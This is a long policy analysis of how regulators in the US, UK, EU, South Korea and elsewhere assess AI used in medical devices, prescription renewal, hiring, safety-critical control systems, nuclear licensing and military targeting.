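The FDA has twice consulted its Digital Health Advisory Committee about generative AI. Medtech Insight's *Generative AI Devices The Focus Of First FDA Digital Health Advisory Committee* reports that the first meeting, in November 2024, covered how to evaluate devices before sale, weigh their benefits and risks, and monitor them afterwards. The second, in November 2025, was on devices for mental health. According to the FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025), the committee's chair, Ami Bhatt, said at the start that the meeting would not focus on broadly available AI tools, which are the ones most people use. Steptoe notes that the FDA has authorised no AI device for mental health, while OpenAI has disclosed that more than a million people a week talk to ChatGPT about suicide.

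On 18 August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI-enabled medical devices, with 26 questions. The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* page says that the paper is not guidance and does not settle whether the agency has the legal power to do what it discusses. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) says formal policy could be months or years away. The FDA accepted its first change control plans in 2020, well before Congress authorised them, so it may also make decisions on individual generative devices before it has a formal policy.

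According to *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026), the FDA would rate a function by how independently it acts, from giving information to acting without supervision, and by how much harm a wrong output could do. It would then look for two kinds of evidence about the finished product. Benchmarks would test its clinical knowledge and safety behaviour, and "clinical confirmation" would check the results against practice. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) lists options for clinical confirmation, including past patient inputs, shadow deployment, standardised patients and prospective studies, and notes that the FDA does not suggest a prospective trial for every device. Covington points out that manufacturers can't yet find out how much evidence each level of risk requires or which functions count as devices, the two things they would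 most want to know.

The paper also addresses products whose makers can't inspect the underlying model, a problem the recruitment firm faces in Europe. A model developer could voluntarily file confidential information with the FDA, and a device maker could refer to the file with the developer's permission. Brigid Bondoc, a lawyer quoted by MedTech Dive, compares this to a capsule supplier that gives its recipe to the regulator but not to the drug company. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) notes that such a file would not authorise the model for any medical use, and that the device maker itself would still have to show that its device is safe and effective.

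The most contentious question is whether the FDA should accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Lenz observes that the agency has offered this trade before but has been reluctant to make it in practice. The FDA is already trying a limited version in its *TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot*, which lets selected US manufacturers supply unauthorised devices to clinics in a government payment programme for chronic conditions. It expects to admit about ten companies in each of four clinical areas. The devices must be for use alongside clinician-supervised outpatient care and must not pose a potential for serious risk. The FDA also looks for a plan to collect and report performance data, and expects each company to apply for authorisation eventually. Limbic's telephone therapy is in the pilot, so patients can receive it before the FDA has reviewed a full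 submission.

The FDA received more than 500 comments, according to *GenAI*, a report by RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports the two-part risk rating but warns that rating risk too high or too low could delay useful products or discourage investment. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that groups representing healthcare providers want technology companies to be responsible for safety and performance, because the makers are best placed to evaluate their tools. That is true of the model itself, but a remote developer can't see whether nurses in a particular hospital have started to ignore its alerts.

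### How do the UK and the EU approach it?

Britain's medicines and devices regulator, the MHRA, has a programme called the AI Airlock, in which regulators and developers test how AI devices fare under current rules and where those rules need to change (MHRA, *Advancing AI regulation in healthcare*, 2026). The second phase ran from April 2025 to March 2026 with seven technologies, including software that writes clinical notes. NHS England entered a tool based on a language model to explore how to improve such a tool quickly without endangering patients (Templeman-Coleman, *Exploring the future of Medical Device regulation with the MHRA’s AI Airlock*, 2026).

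Consistent with Weissman and colleagues, the programme found that devices built on language models begin to do things beyond their original purpose when they lack guardrails. A note-taking tool sold as a clerical aid, for example, might add a likely diagnosis to its summary of a consultation, giving the doctor a diagnostic suggestion that nobody validated. The Airlock also found that the limits in change control plans should reflect what matters clinically. A 2% fall in accuracy may be harmless if it affects the wording of notes but unacceptable if it affects drug doses. Because the programme covered only seven products, it is better at showing where rules are unclear than at measuring how safe such devices are.

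In the EU, makers of higher-risk devices apply to a notified body. VDE (2025), a German technology association, announced that a notified body had certified Prof. Valmed, a tool based on a language model that recommends diagnoses and treatments to health professionals. VDE helped the company through the process and calls Prof. Valmed the first AI tool for clinical decision support with a certificate in Class IIb, the second-highest of four risk classes. More than a year after the certification, the FDA reported that it had authorized no language-model devices. This doesn't prove that European review is easier, because a similar tool might need no review in the US if it met the conditions for clinicians' software.

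The July 2026 amendment left medical devices under both device law and the AI Act, so from August 2028 a device like Prof. Valmed will have to meet both sets of requirements. Manufacturers can't yet tell how much extra evidence they will need, because the Commission still has to identify the AI Act duties that device law already covers.

### Utah's staged trial of prescription renewals

Utah is testing an AI agent under an arrangement closer to the supervised practice of a junior doctor. The agent, built by a company called Doctronic, renews existing prescriptions. According to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, it covers 192 drugs for chronic conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. Independent pharmacists and state regulators reviewed the list. Utah can run the trial because a 2024 programme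 lets it suspend its own licensing and prescribing rules for experiments, but it can't waive federal device law.

HLTH (2026) reported in January that a clinician would review the first 250 prescription renewals by Doctronic's system, then a 10% sample, and that random audits would follow as the system gained autonomy. Doctronic must send the state monthly reports. Utah's medical board objected that the system would authorise renewals without the necessary clinical oversight. In April, the Utah Department of Commerce replied in its *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026) that a physician approves every renewal in the first phase before it goes to a pharmacy, and that reviewers analyse every disagreement and score its risk. Doctronic must show consistent safety before the second phase, in which a clinician reviews prescriptions soon after the system issues them.

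In April the trial was still in its first phase, so there was no evidence yet on how the system performs without prior approval. The first 250 renewals would provide only a weak test. If the system made a harmful mistake in one renewal in 500, it would have about a 61% chance of getting through 250 renewals without one. The next 10,000 renewals would contain about 20 such mistakes, and a 10% sample would miss all of them about one time in eight. The state also needs to know how the renewals are spread across the 192 drugs, because a good record on blood pressure tablets is weak evidence of how the system handles antidepressants.

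The benefit is just as uncertain. In Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, Doctronic founder Pavelle attributes about 30% of the problem of missed medication to friction in getting a prescription. But one of the examples given is patients being unable to afford the drug, which faster renewals will not fix. The trial would be more informative if Utah compared how many patients missed their medicine with the system and without it.

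### Should regulators license AI as they license doctors?

The FDA says its approach is "inspired, at a high level, by how human clinicians are evaluated and credentialed", according to RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*. The case for this is that a general medical assistant will face more kinds of question than anyone can list, so nobody can test them all or apply for approval of each one. Medical boards have the same problem with doctors, so they examine a sample of a doctor's knowledge, require years of supervised work, and can withdraw the licence later.

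But examining a sample works for doctors partly because their skills tend to go together. A doctor who recognises meningitis and a torn aorta will rarely send home a patient with severe asthma. ChatGPT Health recognised the first two conditions every time but usually underestimated the asthma. A model that passes a broad examination may therefore have gaps that examiners would not expect in a person. A vendor may also replace a model within months, whereas a doctor remains the same person after qualifying.

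Licensing would also be legally awkward in the US, where the states license doctors and the FDA regulates products. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some legal experts question the FDA's authority over devices that can do a doctor's work. The states have begun to act on licensing. According to Steptoe, Pennsylvania sued Character.AI in May 2026 for practising medicine without a licence, alleging that its chatbots posed as psychiatrists.

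The FDA's version is more modest than the comparison with doctors suggests, because the agency would still judge each finished device against its intended use. It would have to decide how broad a use to accept. Accepting "answers any question in primary care" would be close to licensing a doctor, while accepting "advises adults with asthma" would be ordinary device approval.

For software that directs treatment or acts on its own, there is a strong case for first approving one narrow use and then adding others one at a time, with a supervised phase for each. Examination results could still save work, because ten companies that build on the same model would not each have to repeat the general tests. An approval should apply to a stated model version, and a replacement should have to pass the examination again. The regulator should also publish the results, because a hospital choosing between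 two authorised products would want to know if, for example, one had failed on asthma. Public reporting is one of the features of medical licensing that the FDA wants to borrow, but it proposes to keep the model developers' files confidential.

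## How do governments outside the EU screen high-risk uses?

Medical device law and the EU's high-risk rules both start with a product and the company that makes it. Governments elsewhere more often regulate the organisation that uses AI to make a decision, and most require little evidence before that use begins. Their rules differ in what triggers a duty, who bears it, what has to happen before use, and who checks. All of them cover hiring in some way, so it is a convenient case for comparison. Suppose again that an employer tells a general chatbot to score 400 CVs, and its recruiters read only the top twenty.

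### The US government's rules for its own AI

The US has no general federal AI law, but the White House sets AI rules for federal agencies. The current rules are in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), a document from the director of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) that officials usually call M-25-21. Under M-25-21, AI is "high-impact" if its output is a principal basis for a decision that significantly affects, for example, someone's rights, safety, or access to work, credit or public services. A use can be high-impact even if a person oversees it. Vought presumes that certain uses qualify, including screening applicants for federal jobs. An official who disagrees about a particular case must explain why in writing to the agency's chief AI officer.

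An agency must test a high-impact use before deploying it, in a way that reflects the results the agency expects in practice. Agencies usually can't inspect a commercial language model, so Vought lets them query the service and observe its output, or send test data to the vendor and get the results back. Querying the service is much better for a screening tool, because a vendor that runs the test itself can pick the prompt that gives the best result.

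The agency must also write an impact assessment. It covers the system's purpose, its expected benefit compared with the existing process, the quality of the data, the model's fitness for the purpose, possible effects on privacy and civil rights, the costs, and a schedule for reassessment. Someone in the agency who did not work on the system must review the assessment, and the official who accepts the risk must see the reviewer's comments and sign. Although the review stays within the agency that wants to use the system, these requirements go further than the EU's fundamental rights impact assessment, which requires neither a measured benefit nor a separate reviewer.

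Agencies can avoid these requirements in two ways. The chief AI officer can waive one if meeting it would increase overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations. The agency must publish a summary of each waiver and confirm every year that it is still justified. The National Archives has said it will grant waivers only in "exceptional circumstances", the National Law Review reports. Small, short pilots are also exempt if the chief AI officer certifies them and people can opt out "when possible". For hiring, the pilot exemption seems riskier than the waiver, because an agency could reject real applicants before anyone had tested the scores.

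The memorandum creates no rights for the public, so a rejected applicant can't sue under it. It also does not cover national security systems.

### What agencies reported after April 2026

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to put these practices in place or stop using the AI. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* describes 28 agencies' progress shortly after the deadline, based on their replies and published inventories.

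| Agency | Position in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | Completed the compliance entries for 90 deployed high-impact uses; withdrew four others from deployment |
| Labor | One high-impact use; paused or ended any that fell short |
| NASA | Said its one high-impact use had the proper guardrails, but its inventory showed monitoring unfinished and no independent review |
| State | Retired one high-impact use; gave no information on appeals for the other two |
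| Environmental Protection Agency | Reclassified one use as not high-impact; another did not yet meet every requirement |
| Energy | Reclassified both its deployed high-impact uses |
| Homeland Security, Justice, Health, Commerce, Transportation | No public update and no reply |

These reports show whether an agency filled in the form, but contain almost nothing about the quality of the tests. An agency's statement can also contradict its own inventory, as NASA's did. Homeland Security's silence is the most serious gap, since its officers use an app called Mobile Fortify to photograph people and identify them by biometric matching. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology told FedScoop that agencies had been working on similar practices since March 2024, under the previous administration, so the deadline can't have surprised them.

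The Energy Department's reclassification matters most for general-purpose AI because the two uses, both at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, included Microsoft's Copilot assistant for office work. The reclassification may well be correct, since an assistant that staff use for any task isn't the principal basis for any particular decision. But if a manager at the laboratory asked Copilot to compare five applicants, that would be a high-impact use, and the inventory would still list the software as not high-impact. An inventory of products will miss such cases unless somebody also asks staff how they use each product.

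### Colorado: from a duty of care to a duty of notice

Colorado passed a broad law on high-risk AI in 2024 and repealed it before it took effect. According to Davis Polk, the law included risk-management programmes, impact assessments and a duty of reasonable care. It was due to take effect in February 2026, but legislators postponed it to June, StateScoop reports. Elon Musk's xAI then sued to block it, and the Justice Department moved to join the case. The department argued that the law violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection because it required AI companies to prevent unintentional differences in outcomes between groups while exempting some discrimination meant to advance diversity. In late April a federal magistrate judge suspended enforcement until the court ruled on xAI's request for an injunction (Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks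 Injunction* (2026)).

Colorado's governor signed a replacement for the Colorado AI Act on 14 May. It applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) notes that xAI's lawsuit could still delay it. The new law drops the duty of care, which removes much of what the Justice Department mainly argued against.

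Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* covers automated output that "materially influences" a decision about someone's education, job, home, loan, insurance, health care or public benefits. The output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome, for example by ranking or scoring people. An employer that uses such output must tell applicants beforehand. Within 30 days of a rejection, it must explain the decision and the part the software played. Rejected applicants can ask for corrections to wrong data and for a human review "to the extent commercially reasonable".

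The definition of that review is stricter than most. The reviewer must be trained, consider the primary evidence, have the authority to change the decision, and not default to the system's output. But the employer has to provide the review only to people who ask for it after a rejection. The law does not require the employer to test the chatbot first.

The law's exclusion for general chatbots resembles paragraph 12 of the European Commission's draft guidelines. A chatbot that informs consumers and answers their questions falls outside the law if nobody has contracted, marketed, configured or intended it for the decisions the law covers and its acceptable-use policy prohibits using it for them. An employer that writes instructions for scoring CVs has configured the chatbot for hiring, so it probably can't rely on the exclusion. The vendor's policy might also fail the test, since the 2024 and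 2025 policies of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic allowed use in hiring subject to human review rather than prohibiting it. Failing the test has little effect on the vendor, however, because developers must provide documentation only for tools they marketed, configured, sold or licensed for such decisions.

The August draft of the implementing rules, the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), adds a useful duty for companies that build on somebody else's model. For example, a firm that builds a hiring product on a third-party language model must, as far as possible, obtain the documentation the law requires from the model's developer and pass it on to customers. But if the developer never sold the model for hiring, there may be no documentation to obtain.

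The hardest question is how to tell whether a score influenced a recruiter. An interim draft of 6 October presumes that it did if the recruiter saw the score and the decision matched it. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, objects on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that this confuses correlation with causation, because the presumption applies even when a recruiter independently reaches the same conclusion as an accurate tool. That is true, but the employer can rebut the presumption by showing that the recruiter independently reviewed substantial information. Recruiters in the University of Washington experiment followed biased recommendations even when they thought the recommendations were poor, so it is reasonable to make the employer produce a record of that review. Employers will have one if their recruiters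 write down their own views before seeing the score.

Crenshaw also opposes giving applicants their scores on request, since people could use them to work out how a proprietary model operates. A rejected applicant can't prove anything with one score, but several hundred applicants who compared theirs might find a pattern. The plaintiffs suing Workday have struggled to find one without employers' data.

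Only the attorney general can enforce the new duties. Until 2030, a company normally gets 60 days to fix a violation if the attorney general considers a fix possible. Legislators gave the attorney general's department $46,190 for the first year, assuming it would need an extra 0.4 of a post. Applicants can still sue under existing discrimination law, and the statute divides fault between developer and deployer. It also voids contract terms that would make one of them pay for the other's discrimination.

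The Colorado Attorney General must adopt the rules by 1 January, the day the law takes effect, and was still taking comments on 26 October. Crenshaw wants a twelve-month grace period after the rules are final. The department has offered only to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjust. Consumer groups, including the privacy organisation EPIC, have called for stronger rules.

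### California: no duty if a person really decides

California's privacy regulator has written rules on automated decisions, which take effect on the same day as Colorado's. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, finds that the two states set very different thresholds. California's rules apply only to businesses that have roughly $28 million in annual revenue, process the data of at least 100,000 consumers or households, or earn most of their revenue from selling or sharing personal data. Colorado's apply to organisations of any size, including nonprofits.

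California also covers only systems that replace or substantially replace human decisions. The rules don't apply if a person knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. Otherwise, the business must explain the system to people before using it, let them either opt out or appeal to a person who can overturn the result, and give them information about the decision on request. The same regulations require businesses to assess the privacy risks before use, though those that began using a system before 2026 have until the end of 2027 to do so.

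In hiring, an employer need not offer an opt-out or appeal if it uses the system solely to assess applicants' ability to do the job, and the system works for that purpose without unlawful discrimination. To rely on this exception, an employer would need some evidence that its chatbot picks good candidates fairly. That gives it a reason to run a local test, which isn't in Colorado's law. California's employment discrimination rules give it another reason. Since October 2025, they have made an employer's bias testing, or the lack of it, relevant when an applicant sues.

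### South Korea and the UK

South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026, is closer to the EU's approach. It covers "high-impact" AI, meaning systems that could significantly affect life, safety or basic rights in listed fields such as energy, health care, transport, hiring and lending. Companies must check in advance whether the AI products or services they supply are high-impact, and can ask the science ministry to confirm. For those that are, companies must manage the risks, be able to explain results as far as technically feasible, protect users, arrange human oversight and keep records.

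South Korea's AI Basic Act requires less proof than the EU's AI Act. Suppliers need only "endeavour" to assess the effect on basic rights and to obtain outside certification, though public bodies must give preference to products that have had an impact assessment. The maximum fine is 30 million won, roughly $20,000, and the government promised to wait at least a year before imposing any fines. For a large vendor, losing public contracts would be a stronger incentive than the fine.

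The UK has relied on its existing regulators instead of passing a general AI law. In 2023 the government gave them five principles, including safety, fairness and the ability to contest decisions, but did not put these into statute. Job applicants, for example, are protected mainly by equality and data protection law. An employer must carry out a data protection impact assessment before processing personal data in a way that is likely to put people at high risk, but has to consult the data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, only if it can't reduce that risk. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 gave companies more freedom to make significant decisions without meaningful human involvement, but they must still let people contest the result and ask for a person to review it.

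Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, can audit companies without waiting for a complaint. In 2024 it published the results of its audits of AI recruitment tool suppliers, with nearly 300 recommendations. Some tools let recruiters filter out candidates with certain protected characteristics, and some guessed gender or ethnicity from a candidate's name. The audits were voluntary, so the worst suppliers probably did not take part.

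### One chatbot under five sets of rules

| Rules | What triggers the duty | Who bears it | Before use | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US federal memorandum | Output is a principal basis for a significant decision | Federal agency | Test, impact assessment, internal review | The agency, which reports to OMB |
| Colorado | Output affects the decision and is not trivial | Employer; developer if it sold the tool for this | Notice to applicants | Attorney general, afterwards |
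| California | Output replaces a human decision | Larger businesses | Notice, risk assessment | State regulators, afterwards |
| South Korea | Significant effect in a listed field | Supplier of the AI product or service | Risk management, oversight, records | Science ministry |
| UK | Existing data protection and equality law | Mainly the employer | Data protection assessment if the risk is high | Data protection regulator, tribunals |

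If a US federal agency screened applicants this way, it would have to test the chatbot first. Its recruiters would never look at the 380 people below the top twenty, so the score would clearly be the principal basis for rejecting them. If the recruiters read all 400 CVs, the agency could argue that the score was only one input, and might convince its own chief AI officer.

Having recruiters read every CV would end a private employer's duties in Colorado only if the employer could show that the recruiters had reached their own conclusions. In California, the duties would end if the recruiters properly analysed the CVs. Under the original arrangement, a person chose whom to interview, but nobody made a decision about the 380 applicants, so the rules on automated decisions probably apply to them.

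In South Korea the employer probably has no duties under the AI Basic Act, because it receives an AI service rather than supplying one. A vendor that sold a dedicated screening tool would have duties under the Act, but it is less clear whether the vendor of a general chatbot would. The European Commission is trying to solve much the same problem in its guidelines. In the UK the 380 rejected applicants could contest the decisions if they knew that software had made them.

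Of these five, only the US federal rules clearly require evidence that the chatbot's scores are sound before the first applicant is rejected. They do not apply to private employers, which do most of the hiring. A later administration can also withdraw them without a vote in Congress, as happened when Vought's memorandum replaced an earlier one.

### Frontier-model laws answer a different question

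A vendor can comply fully with California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act without knowing whether its model can screen job applicants, though an employer could easily mistake that compliance for evidence that it can. SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and the RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both require the largest developers of the most capable models to publish safety frameworks and report serious safety incidents. SB 53 covers catastrophic risk, defined as a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. A chatbot that ranked every woman below every man would not meet that definition. Compliance with the EU's systemic-risk duties likewise doesn't show whether a model can screen applicants.

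### One general law, or separate rules for each sector?

The case for regulating by sector is that suitability depends on the use. A medical regulator can recognize a missed emergency, and a bank supervisor already examines how lenders make decisions. A general law has to cover both with the same wording, and duplicates existing rules. Colorado's legislators partly accepted this argument. Holland & Knight (2026) points to special provisions in the new law for health providers, insurers, creditors, schools and FDA-regulated devices, which the 2024 law lacked or had barely developed. An insurer subject to Colorado's rules on insurance algorithms automatically counts as complying with the new law, except when it hires staff.

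A general law can also cover uses that no sector regulator reviews. After Colorado exempted the sectors with their own regulators, much of what remained was hiring and housing, where no specialist body inspects the tools. Language model developers don't belong to any one sector, so with only sector rules, a hospital, a bank and a landlord would each have to get the same information from the developer under different rules, or go without. A general law can require the developer to supply that information once.

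Critics of general laws usually object to their cost. Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* reports that many in the technology industry feared the 2024 law would drive companies out of the state. Nobody can check that prediction, because the law never took effect. Crenshaw complains that the state hasn't published a quantitative estimate of the new rules' cost. That criticism is fair, and the state could easily address it.

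The limited evidence on compliance suggests that the choice between general and sectoral rules matters less than whether anyone checks that the rules are followed. New York City has a narrow law of the kind that supporters of sectoral rules might favour. Since 2023, it has required employers to commission an independent bias audit before using certain automated hiring tools, and to publish a summary. Researchers who examined 391 employers' websites found 18 audit reports. They could not tell how many of the other employers were breaking the law, because it covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, and each employer decides for itself whether its tool does. US agencies used similar discretion when they reclassified their systems in April.

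A workable arrangement would probably combine the two approaches. A general law would require developers to document their models and employers to declare when software has scored an applicant, while bodies with relevant expertise would test samples of the tools in use. The British audits are the nearest example of this testing, and would be more informative if suppliers could not refuse to take part. Colorado will require the declarations but will have very few staff to follow them up, as it is adding only 0.4 of a post. From January 2028, its attorney general must report each year how many cases the office has brought and how many companies failed to fix a violation in time. Low numbers could mean either that employers are complying or that the office has not checked.

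## Should general-purpose models be used in safety-critical control and military decisions?

A wrong command to an aircraft, a nuclear reactor or a missile can kill hundreds of people before anyone can intervene, whereas a hiring tool that rejects the wrong applicant harms one person, who can sometimes appeal. Engineers in safety-critical fields demand stronger evidence as the consequences of failure get worse, and nobody has produced that evidence for a language model in the most dangerous functions. A model can still search documents, draft reports and advise operators. It could perhaps also control some equipment, if a simpler device limits the damage the model can do.

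### Reliability according to severity

Under the European certification rules for large aeroplanes, CS-25, a manufacturer classifies each possible failure by its effect. The effect determines how rare the failure must be and how strictly the manufacturer must develop any software that could cause it.

| Effect of the failure | Highest acceptable probability per flight hour | Software level |
|---|---|---|
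| Slightly smaller safety margins | About 1 in 1,000 | D |
| Much smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 | C |
| Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | About 1 in 10 million | B |
| Many deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | About 1 in 1 billion | A |

Testing can't confirm a failure rate of 1 in 1 billion, so the aviation software standard, DO-178C, regulates how developers work. At Level A, they must trace every requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it, and account for any code that no requirement calls for.

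Industrial plants set reliability targets for the equipment that prevents accidents, and the general standard, IEC 61508, has four levels. Equipment that rarely has to act may fail up to once in every 10 times it is needed at the lowest level, and up to once in 10,000 at the highest. Nuclear designers also require protection to work after any single component has failed, and they often add a backup based on different technology. The Sizewell B power station in England, for example, has a computerised protection system and a second that uses no software.

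These methods assume that somebody has written down what the software must do and can point to the part that does it. Nobody can do this for a language model. Its developers never wrote a rule for a stuck valve, and no engineer can say which of its billions of weights determine its response to one. Measuring how much of the code the tests run doesn't help much either, because a single prompt runs nearly all of it, and what the model has learned is in the weights.

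An engineer can freeze the model's version and remove the randomness from its output, so that the same input always gives the same answer. Even then, the engineer can't use the model's answer to one description of a fault to predict its answer to a slightly different description.

### What the authorities have published

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Those requirements apply to aircraft only through aviation law, so manufacturers will have to follow EASA's version. According to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025), the proposal prepares the industry for AI that assists people (Level 1) and AI that works alongside them (Level 2). It covers systems that learn from data, including those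 trained on labelled examples, such as pictures of runways (supervised learning), and those that find patterns in unlabelled data (unsupervised learning). EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply the general framework to each branch of aviation.

Language models fit these categories poorly because developers first train them to predict text and then usually refine them by reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* lists a wider technical scope among the agency's plans for 2024 to 2027, so EASA may cover more techniques later.

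The evidence EASA expects is a bigger obstacle. In a 2026 paper, EASA asks for proof that a system works safely within its "declared operational domain", the conditions its developer says it is suitable for. It also asks for controls on how the developer collected, selected and labelled the data. A company that built a cockpit assistant on a commercial language model could declare a narrow domain and test the assistant there. But, like the recruitment firm, it couldn't account for the model's training data.

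EASA's earlier concept paper covers only AI built for specific jobs. According to the essay *EASA AI Concept Paper*, EASA considers artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical machine that could do anything, beyond what it can currently certify. This doesn't exclude today's language models, but an applicant would have to present one as a system for a specific job.

The main recent guidance for industrial control is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US cybersecurity agency CISA wrote with eight other agencies from the US and six allied countries. Operational technology is the equipment and software that runs physical processes, such as water treatment. CISA accepts that AI can make these processes more efficient and improve decisions, but warns that models of a process can drift over time and that AI can lead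 to safety procedures being bypassed. For example, a model trained when a waterworks' pumps were new might misjudge how quickly they respond once worn. A model told to keep the water flowing might recommend switching off an alarm that keeps interrupting the supply.

In September 2024, the nuclear regulators of the US, the UK and Canada published joint principles, *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*. The principles link the scrutiny an AI system needs to the consequences of its failure and to how independently it acts. On that basis, a tool that finds a passage in a reactor's safety documents needs far less scrutiny than one that moves the control rods.

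### Can language models help to license reactors?

Paperwork is the easiest place to start using general-purpose models in safety-critical work. *AI-aided Document Framework for Certification of Novel Aircraft Propulsion Systems* (2025), for instance, proposes using language models to help engineers trace information across large sets of aviation regulations. If the model links a design to the wrong rule, an engineer can open the rule and see the mistake.

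Nuclear licensing is more controversial. An executive order gives the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission 18 months to decide on applications to build and operate reactors. The American Nuclear Society's *ORNL, INL make deals on AI for nuclear licensing* reports that the Energy Department's laboratories and private companies are developing generative AI tools and simulations to get designs through licensing.

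The AI Now Institute, a research group that often criticises the AI industry, objects to this in *Fission for Algorithms* (2025). It also sees a possible conflict of interest in AI companies' investments in the reactors that would power their data centres. The institute's *Ban the Use of AI in the Nuclear-Energy Permitting Process* calls for a federal ban on generative AI in permitting. It argues that language models invent facts and overgeneralise scientific conclusions, and that even a tiny error could compromise a safety threshold.

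Atomic Canyon, a company developing such tools with Oak Ridge National Laboratory, made its case in July 2025, before AI Now's report, so it did not answer these objections directly. According to Axios' *AI-nuclear partnership aims to streamline licensing* (2025), the partners plan to use detailed simulations to ensure that designs are safe, and AI to automate parts of the review. The argument for AI is that the NRC and the industry will need a lot of help to meet the deadlines.

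The deadlines are a good reason to want help, but they don't show that the help is accurate. One of the studies AI Now cites dates from November 2024 and tests short factual questions, so it is weak evidence of how current models perform when given the licensing documents. A complete ban would also cover search tools that return a passage and its page number, which an engineer can check in a minute.

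AI Now's objection is much stronger when a model drafts the safety analysis. A wrong temperature limit is hard to spot in a fluent 500-page document, and reviewers working to an 18-month deadline may trust it. A sensible compromise would let models find and organise material, but require validated engineering software for every calculation and a named engineer to sign each safety claim.

Some proposals go well beyond licensing. In the AI Now Institute's *Atoms for Algorithms*, head AI scientist Heidy Khlaaf criticises Energy Department slides that, in Khlaaf's reading, envisage eliminating human intervention. Running a plant this way would require the kind of evidence that aviation demands at Level A, which a model's good record with documents would not provide.

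### Designs that limit what a model can cause

If nobody can show that a model is reliable enough, engineers can instead limit the consequences of its errors. EASA accepted in its 2021 draft of *First usable guidance for Level 1 machine learning applications* that developers might not always be able to open the "AI black box" far enough and might have to address the remaining risk in other ways.

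Suppose a chemical plant lets a language model adjust the flow of ingredients into a tank that will explode at 200°C. A separate device with its own thermometer shuts off the ingredients and fully opens the cooling valve at 150°C. The model can't change that setting or switch the device off. Instead of proving that the model never gives a dangerous command, the engineers then have to prove that the device works and acts early enough, even when the tank is heating as fast as the model could make it. The device is simple enough to analyse completely and test at every relevant temperature.

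The quality of the model still matters because the device can fail. Suppose it fails once in every 1,000 times it is needed. If ordinary controls let the tank reach 150°C once in ten years, there would be an explosion about once in 10,000 years on average. If the model lets it happen once a week, there would be one about every 19 years. The operator should therefore record how often the device has to act and withdraw the model if the number rises.

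An operator who trusts the model may also disable the protective device on the model's advice. This is one way the safety bypasses that CISA warns about can occur. Requiring a physical key and a second person's approval would make this harder.

The method works best when the danger is easy to measure and the equipment has a safe state to return to. A chemical plant can usually shut down, but an aircraft can't stop in mid-air, so its limiting device has to hand control to a simpler system that can keep it flying. In military targeting, the danger is hard to measure because no sensor can reliably detect whether a building is a school.

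### What does US weapons policy review?

The AI Act exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes, so armed forces largely review their own. The main US policy on autonomy is the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), which covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons from design to use. It requires realistic testing, and weapons must allow commanders and operators to exercise appropriate human judgement over the use of force. Some weapons need senior officials' approval before development and again before deployment, and a flow chart helps staff decide which ones.

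The directive does not ban autonomous weapons, although a former Pentagon official writes in War on the Rocks that many people inside the Pentagon thought it did. Breaking Defense reports that the 2023 revision added clarifications and a working group but no major new limits on development.

The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. A language model that reads intelligence reports and suggests targets doesn't meet this definition if a person decides whether to fire. It therefore probably doesn't need the senior review, even if that person accepts nearly every suggestion. This is a serious gap for general-purpose models, which are more likely to be used for intelligence and planning than for guiding missiles.

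*Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues for treating the whole chain of software that leads to a strike as a weapon system in its own right. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* favours tightening the existing definitions instead. On 5 June 2026, a presidential memorandum ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and review it every year after that. The update was still pending in July, so anyone relying on the 2023 text should check whether a new version has replaced it.

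### What is known about the Minab school strike

The US-Israeli war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, shows that much may depend on software that only supports a decision. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that Maven, an AI-enabled targeting system from the software company Palantir, helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike hit a school in Minab and killed about 120 children. Press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

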